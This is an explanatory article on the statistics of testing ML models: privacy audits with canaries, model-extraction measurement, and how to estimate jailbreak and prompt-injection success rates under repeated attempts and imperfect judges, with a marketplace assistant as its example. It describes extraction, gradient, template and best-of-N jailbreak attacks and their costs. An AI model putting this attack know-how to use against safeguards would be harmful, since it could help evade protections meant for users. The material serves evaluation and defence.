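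Early audits trained a model hundreds of times. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, need only one run. The auditor prepares a set of test records, called canaries, and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor guesses that the canaries with the highest scores were in and those with the lowest were out, and makes no guess about the rest. If δ is negligible, differential privacy limits the chance that a guess is right to

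e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

which is 73% for ε = 1 and 98% for ε = 4. Suppose the auditor makes 1,000 guesses and 800 are right. With 95% confidence, the true rate is at least 77.8%, so ε is at least ln(0.778 / 0.222), or about 1.25. The number of guesses limits what an audit can show. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 prove only that ε is at least 3.5.

Steinke and colleagues used 5,000 canaries on CIFAR-10. For models with proven upper limits on ε of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit showed that ε was at least 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 respectively. The true value could lie anywhere between the two figures. These results required an unusually powerful auditor, who saw every step of training and could insert artificial gradients. The canaries lowered accuracy from 78% to 76% in the model with a limit of 8.

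An audit can also measure leaks from models trained without differential privacy. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) notes that the canary scores give a true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. But with 5,000 canaries, only about 2,500 stay out of the training data, and a 0.1% false-positive rate would mean only two or three false positives among them. It would take 20,000 canaries to expect ten false positives.

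One-run methods save computing, but *UniAud* (2025) reports that they are worse at detecting leaks, especially as the number of canaries grows. Jälkö and colleagues note that real records may be more or less vulnerable than the canaries.

*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) audits a model after release, using records already known to be in or out of the training data. Because these records were not randomly assigned to the two groups, the method has to correct for other differences between them, such as the summer and winter light in the marketplace's photographs. The reliability of the result depends on how well it does this.

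### Model extraction

To simulate theft, the team sends queries to its own model, trains a copy on the answers and compares the copy with the original. The answers must contain exactly what customers receive, since class probabilities give a thief more information than a label alone.

The copy needs two scores. Accuracy is the share of inputs that the copy gets right, and agreement is the share on which the copy and the original give the same answer. If the original is 94% accurate and the copy 90%, they could agree on anywhere from 84% to 96% of inputs. Accuracy matters to a thief who wants a free classifier, but agreement matters to one planning an evasion attack, who can run white-box attacks on a close copy and get results that may also fool the original. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) calls agreement "fidelity" and notes that high fidelity makes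 a copy very valuable for further attacks.

Scoring copies by accuracy can rank attacks very differently from scoring them by how closely their answers match the original's. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compared six ways of copying a language model with 1,000 queries each. The copy made with an attack called Model Leeching averaged 61% accuracy on six tasks, close to the best result, but its answers resembled the original's the least. The copy whose answers most resembled the original's did not have the highest accuracy.

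Results from a single query count show little about how the threat grows with more queries. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's outputs, recommends plotting agreement against the number of queries. It also recommends that researchers define what counts as a query, because one request for an explanation may run the model many times.

The marketplace could train copies on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of the model's answers and measure how often each copy agrees with the model on its 10,000 test images. At 85% agreement, the sampling error is 0.7 percentage points either way. Agreement could also change if the copy were trained on answers to different queries, so the team should repeat each size a few times. In *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026), final agreement differed by up to 4.4 points between separate sets of runs.

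The team pays no query fees when it runs the test on its own computers, but it can use the number of queries to work out what a thief would pay. At €1 per thousand predictions, 100,000 answers cost €100. Labelling the same photographs by hand at five cents each would cost €5,000, or 50 times as much. The company could raise the price, limit queries per customer or return only labels, then repeat the test to see how much each change helps. Providers usually charge for language models by the token. If each query uses 1,000 tokens, including the response, at €10 per million, 1,000 queries cost €10.

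ART's extraction attacks are a reasonable start for testing an image classifier, as long as the team replaces the default query counts. A team testing a language model needs tools built for text.

### What can a team conclude without retraining?

A team without the budget to retrain its model can still run the full extraction test if it can train the copies, because the test works on the finished model. For poisoning, the team can scan for backdoors and check who can alter the training data. If the scan finds nothing, the team can report that it found no trigger of the kinds it looked for, but it can't give a success rate for future attacks.

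For membership inference, Jebreel and colleagues suggest a check that takes minutes, in which the team divides the model's average error on test data by its average error on training data. The leakiest CIFAR-10 classifier in their table had a ratio of 71, and the two better-trained ones had ratios of 1.9 and 1.4. Across 41 configurations, higher ratios were associated with more successful attacks. A high ratio is therefore a good reason to delay release, but a low one doesn't show that the model is safe. Among the models with ratios below 2 that they describe in detail, LiRA found between 0.1% and 4.5% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Because the ratio is based on averages, it also can't show which sellers are most exposed.

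A better option for the marketplace, which retrains every month anyway, is to choose 5,000 ordinary photographs before the next run and toss a coin for each to decide whether to include it. This adds no training time and leaves about 2,500 images out of the training set. Ordinary photographs make weaker canaries than artificial ones, so a low result would not rule out a larger leak. However, they don't add false labels to the training data of a model that customers will use.

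## What changes when the model generates text?

The marketplace's classifier gives the same photograph the same label every time. Suppose the company now adds an assistant that writes listings for sellers and must never write one for a banned knife. The assistant chooses its words partly at random, so a seller whose request fails can repeat it and may succeed. There is also no set of correct answers to compare the replies with, so a judge, either a person or a program, has to read each reply and decide whether it is a listing for a banned knife, and judges make mistakes.

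A setting called temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, but even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical replies. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chip maker Qualcomm, sent each of 20 harmless prompts ten times to two commercial models at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5's replies were identical 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's were identical only 58.5%.

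### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 1% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

Attempts are seldom independent, though, because some prompts are much easier to exploit than others. If 100 attempts on one prompt have failed, that prompt is probably hard to exploit, and the next attempt will probably fail too. The chance of at least one success over many attempts can therefore vary widely, even when the average success rate is 1% per attempt.

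| How the 1% average is spread over prompts | Broken after 1 attempt | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has a 1% chance | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| Uneven (α = 0.5) | 1% | 43% | 78% |
| Very uneven (α = 0.1) | 1% | 22% | 37% |
| One prompt in 100 always works, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The two middle rows assume the prompts' chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. With the average fixed, a smaller α means more prompts have a chance close to zero.

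Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used this curve to predict the results of long tests from short ones. (They are not the team behind PROSAC.) The tester makes n attempts on each prompt, estimates α from the number of successes per prompt, and calculates

share broken after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − share broken after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

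If attacks succeed on 40% of prompts within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the predicted share for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.6 × 0.1^0.3, or 70%.

The researchers tried this on 159 prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, with three attack methods, two models and two judges. Predictions for 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method was off by 12.04 points because it treated any prompt that had survived 100 attempts as unbreakable. The beta curve instead assumes that every prompt breaks eventually. Feng and colleagues also give a version in which some prompts never break, but after 100 attempts it is hard to tell those from prompts with a one in 100,000 chance of breaking on each attempt.

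The ranking of attack methods can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on a single attempt, had overtaken it by 15 attempts, and led by 93% to 75% after 1,000.

### What does an attack success rate count?

In tests of text models, the attack success rate is usually the share of goals that the attacker achieves (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Comparison requires valid measurement*), although the name suggests the share of attacks that succeed. Suppose the marketplace's tester tries to get listings for 50 banned items, with 100 attempts for each, and gets at least one listing for 20 of them. The attack success rate is 40%, even if only 30 of the 5,000 attempts worked.

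Chouldechova and colleagues examine an earlier paper that reported an attack success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival on the same model. The paper's own method got 392 replies to each prompt, and only the reply that a scoring program rated most harmful was kept. The rival method got one reply per prompt. With 392 independent tries, a prompt with a 1% chance of success per reply succeeds at least once 98% of the time, so the two figures can't show which method is better.

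Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition contributes, using Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 replies rose with temperature. Raising the temperature made many prompts less likely to work on any one try but raised others' chances slightly above zero, which can be enough over 49 tries. In another test, plain requests repeated 50 times succeeded on 83% of goals. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier comparison had scored 88%, though with a different judge. A new attack should therefore have to beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

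The choice of prompts also matters. One benchmark in the same paper had ten prompts about political activities that were supposed to violate developers' policies. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of them would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two would not, so a high success rate on these prompts is weak evidence that a model is unsafe. The marketplace's test plan should likewise specify whether a listing for an ordinary kitchen knife counts as a success.

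A report can also mix up prompts and replies. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which reported harmful replies in four cases out of 328 prompts. The testers had generated five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If one harmful reply was enough to count a prompt, there were between 4 and 20 harmful replies, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per reply. The card doesn't give the exact rate per reply, which matters because customers receive individual replies.

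### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Let t be the share of real successes that the judge flags, f the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake, and p the true success rate. Then

measured rate = t·p + f·(1 − p)

Two equally safe models can get different scores if the judge makes different kinds of errors on their replies. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on both models, and the judge correctly labels about 80% of each model's replies. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes on the first model and raises more false alarms on the second.

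Solving the equation for p gives the correction, known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

p = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for tests in which a language model acts as the judge. Suppose the marketplace's judge flags 120 of 1,000 replies, or 12%. People then label a separate set of replies, and the judge turns out to flag 80% of the real successes and 5% of the harmless ones. The corrected rate is

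(0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 9.3%

The estimates of t and f have sampling errors of their own, so the interval has to include them. If m is the measured rate, the standard error is approximately

SE(p) = √( SE(m)² + p²·SE(t)² + (1 − p)²·SE(f)² ) / (t − f)

If the labelled set has 100 real successes and 200 harmless replies, the 95% interval runs from 4.7% to 14.0%, which is more than twice as wide as the interval for the uncorrected rate. Most of the extra width comes from uncertainty in f, because most replies are harmless. Labelling 1,000 harmless replies instead of 200 would reduce the margin of error from 4.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

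When replies come in groups, you can calculate the interval by resampling whole groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a judge that compares reviews of scientific papers. It resamples whole papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for the judge's error rates and applying the correction. The marketplace could do the same with whole prompts.

The correction becomes unreliable if the judge is barely better than chance, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. With t = 55% and f = 45%, a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. The correction also needs enough labelled examples. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

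### How bad are the judges?

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, checked automatic judges against human labels on 6,642 replies from attacks on four models. An automatic judge had flagged every reply as harmful, but people agreed in 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside that number, but its description of the scores fits 22%.) The researchers then gave four other judges a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and on average these judges did only slightly better than chance. Combining several judges didn't help, because they often made the same mistakes.

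The coin-flip result applies to replies that are hard to judge. The first judge had flagged all of them, so the set left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right, which make up most of the replies in an ordinary test. The human labels also counted partial compliance as harmful, even when the instructions wouldn't have worked. A judge's accuracy on all replies is probably higher, but the flagged replies determine the measured attack success rate.

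Schwinn and colleagues corrected attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful. In the marketplace's example, where the precision is 62%, this method gives a success rate of 7.5% instead of 9.3% because it doesn't add back the successes that the judge missed. The researchers couldn't estimate the misses because they had labelled only flagged replies.

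Repeated attempts make false alarms much more damaging. Suppose a model never produces harmful replies, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies at random. After 100 attempts per prompt, the model would appear broken on 63% of prompts. In one of Schwinn and colleagues' comparisons, the attack that relied most on repetition had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after it. They recommend collecting several flagged replies per prompt instead of stopping at the first. For a small test, people could check all the flagged replies.

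Missed successes matter most when the judge finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure in a live AI agent, and concluded that a 0% reading from such a judge can't put an upper bound on the true rate without human labels. If labels show that a judge catches 20% of individual successes, the team can adjust the zero-failure formula. Ruling out a 1% success rate then takes 1,497 prompts instead of 299.

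### What can a clean result prove?

Kaur's July 2026 study gives the chance of false certification for tests that allow no harmful replies, assuming a perfect judge and independent prompts.

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Below 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

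The largest of the eight public test sets in the study has 2,100 prompts. Sets this small can rule out common failures but not rare ones.

Detecting an improvement is harder. Kaur simulated comparisons between two models, one with half the harm rate of the other. When the rates were 1% and 0.5%, a test set of 250 prompts detected the difference 14.9% of the time, and one of 2,100 prompts detected it 59.3% of the time. When the higher rate was 8%, half of the eight test sets reached 80% power, meaning at least an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kaur treats the two models' results as unrelated. If both models answer the same prompts, and every prompt that draws a harmful response from the safer model also draws one from the other, about 1,570 prompts are enough for 80% power at the 1% and 0.5% rates, a third of what Kaur's method requires.

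Kaur also proposes a criterion based on how far a result should change the tester's mind. Let p₁ be the harm rate of an unsafe model and p₀ that of an acceptable one. After n prompts without a failure, the tester multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by the likelihood ratio

Λ = [ (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀) ]ⁿ

With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, Λ is 0.073, so even odds become about 1 to 14. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77 and the odds hardly move. To bring Λ down to a chosen value τ, the tester needs

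n ≥ ln(τ) / ln[ (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀) ]

Kaur derives τ from how bad each wrong decision would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the model is equally likely to be either before testing, τ is 0.01. Testing then takes 915 prompts if the unsafe rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the acceptable rate is half the unsafe rate. If an acceptable model never failed, 459 prompts would be enough at the 1% unsafe rate.

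The same formula works for skilled testers who adapt each prompt to the last reply, but the whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, a failure lowers those odds by a factor of only 1.5. To interpret a failure, the tester therefore has to know how often the campaign succeeds against acceptable models as well as unsafe ones. The tester should measure the success rate against unsafe models on a model with a known weakness.

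### More prompts or more attempts?

Suppose the team sends each of 1,000 prompts to the assistant five times, and the results for one prompt have a correlation of ρ = 0.5. The formula for near-duplicate photographs applies here too. With n prompts and m attempts on each,

effective number of trials = n·m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 5,000 / 3 ≈ 1,670

Adding more attempts per prompt can't raise the effective sample size above n/ρ, or 2,000. This rule applies to estimates of the average success rate per attempt. If the team instead reports the share of prompts that break at least once in five attempts, it has 1,000 results, one per prompt.

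To divide a fixed number of attempts T = n·m, start from the variance of the average success rate p̂:

Var(p̂) = p(1 − p) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / T

Only m can change on the right-hand side, and the variance is smallest at m = 1. The team should therefore try each prompt once and use as many different prompts as possible. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a different measurement.

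That assumes new prompts cost nothing. If writing and checking a prompt costs c and each attempt costs a, the total cost is n(c + m·a). For a fixed total, the variance is proportional to

(c + m·a) · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

m = √( (c/a) · (1 − ρ)/ρ )

If a prompt costs €2, an attempt costs 5 cents including the judge, and ρ = 0.5, the best number of attempts per prompt is √40, or about six. With €1,000, the team can then afford 434 prompts with six attempts each, which are worth 744 independent trials. Trying each prompt once would give 487, and trying each 20 times would give 634.

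When a standard benchmark has a fixed set of prompts, the team can't add more. For this case, *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) recommends a short first round, followed by further attempts at each prompt in proportion to how much its results vary. A prompt that works half the time gets about five times as many as one that works 1% of the time. The team can also vary the wording. On a general-knowledge test, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributed about 80% of the variance to the choice of questions and 2.7% to the wording of the prompts. Its method added new questions first, then new wordings once the questions ran out.

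A few repeats are still useful for measuring how much a model's results vary between runs. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) used disagreements between runs to calculate narrower intervals. On a programming benchmark with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, these intervals were narrower on average than those from random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

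### A study of randomness in jailbreak results

These formulas help in reading the May 2026 study by Monteuuis and colleagues, which measured how randomness affects the success rates of jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to ignore its safety training. The researchers tested four attack methods on five models and counted an attack as successful only if the judge flagged the result in all k verdicts. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points.

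Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single verdict overstates success. But requiring ten harmful verdicts would lower the rate even if every flagged reply were truly harmful. A judge that flags a harmful reply 90% of the time will flag it ten times in a row only 35% of the time. The study has no human labels, so we can't tell which rate is closer to the truth.

The judge's temperature had the largest effect. At zero, the ten verdicts always agreed, so raising k made no difference. At 1, the ten-verdict rate for one attack was 32% instead of 86%. The study's introduction describes this 54-point gap as an increase in the single-verdict rate, which contradicts its results section. A temperature of zero makes a judge consistent, but the judge may still repeat the same mistake.

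The study's confidence intervals are probably much too narrow. According to an appendix, they are based on 5,000 independent results, from 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each. If results from the same prompt have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the margin near a rate of 50% would be ±2.4 points instead of ±1.4. But the main text mentions a set of only ten prompts, and the benchmark they came from has just 100 harmful behaviours. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of two, as they would be with ten prompts and five seeds. With the same correlation, those 50 results would be worth about 17 independent ones, and the margin would be more than ±20 points. The size of the main effect is therefore uncertain, but its direction is certain because adding verdicts can only lower the rate.

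Fifty different prompts with one seed each would have estimated the success rates about as well as 50 independent trials, but would not have shown how much results vary between seeds, which was one of the study's aims. Two seeds on each of 25 prompts would have allowed estimates of both the success rates and the variation between seeds, with an effective sample size of 33.

### The computing cost of an attack

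A count of attempts treats all attempts as equal, although one may take many times more computing than another. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count arithmetic operations instead. For a model with W weights and a text of L tokens,

operations in a forward pass ≈ 2·W·L

and a backward pass takes about twice as many. The researchers add up the operations at each step of an attack and plot the share of prompts broken against the average total. Their main measure is the number of operations at which an attack has broken half of the prompts. The table gives it in trillions for three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on 200 HarmBench prompts.

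| Type of attack | 0.5 billion weights | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 |
| A second language model revises the prompt | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 |

The gradient attack needed 20 times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest, while the template attack needed less than three times as much. An attacker can choose whichever needs less, and the templates still broke 94% of prompts on the largest model within ten steps. Even the gradient attack is inexpensive. A GPU that performs 100 trillion operations a second would need four seconds for 400 trillion, which costs about a third of a cent at €3 an hour.

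Extra safety training had mixed effects on another model, Qwen3-4B. Within ten steps, the gradient attack succeeded on 36% of prompts against the ordinary version and 67% against the safety-trained one, while the success rate of attacks that revised the prompt fell from 98% to 75%. The effort needed to break the safety-trained version also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm. In a different model family, the template attack's success rate rose from 50% after an early stage of safety training to 90% in the final version. A team should therefore test the exact version it plans to release, with more than one type of attack.

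The published totals seem to leave out most of the judge's computation. The judge had 8 billion weights and processed about 2,000 tokens per reply, so by the paper's formula one verdict takes about 32 trillion operations, four times the total for the template attack on the smallest model. A real attacker may not need an automatic judge, but a tester does and should include it in the test budget. One run over 200 prompts took half an hour to an hour of GPU time for each of the less compute-intensive attacks and 3 to 10 hours for the gradient attack. The researchers ran everything ten times with different seeds. At the same rental price, the ten gradient attack runs would cost €90 to €300 per model.

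### Prompt-injection figures in system cards

AI developers publish system cards, which describe their tests of a new model. Many include results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates results by environment, number of attempts and safeguards, VentureBeat reported. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate without safeguards would have reached 78.6% after eight attempts, so the 200-attempt result could not have been predicted from the single-attempt figure alone.

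In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts on the same model succeeded. If the attempts were independent, this gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the success rate. If all 200 used the same scenario, the result is weak evidence about other scenarios.

The number of scenarios matters just as much for small percentages. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 gives a success rate of 0.41% for prompt injection in coding, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If there were 40 scenarios, 0.41% would be about 33 successes in 8,000 attempts. Those successes could all come from one scenario, where about a sixth of attempts would succeed, or be spread across many. The average would be the same, but an attacker who can choose the scenario would do far better in the first case.

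Outside benchmarks make developers easier to compare if every model is tested with the same number of attempts and the same judge. Anthropic states in the same card that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is more resistant than Sonnet 4.6, based partly on a new benchmark. A new benchmark can show progress only if the developer also runs the older model on it.

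Most published results are hard to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, found that organisations use different threat models, numbers of attempts, judges and ways of reporting. Kaur examined nine public documents on frontier models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and tests. None of the documents gave the correlation between replies to the same prompt.

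The marketplace could report its test like this: "We tried 400 prompts, 20 times each, to get listings for banned knives. A prompt succeeded if at least one reply was a usable listing, and people confirmed every reply that the automatic judge flagged. Sixty prompts succeeded, or 15%, with a 95% interval of 11.8% to 18.8% based on the 400 prompts. In a separate labelled sample, the judge missed 20% of usable listings, so the true rate is probably higher."
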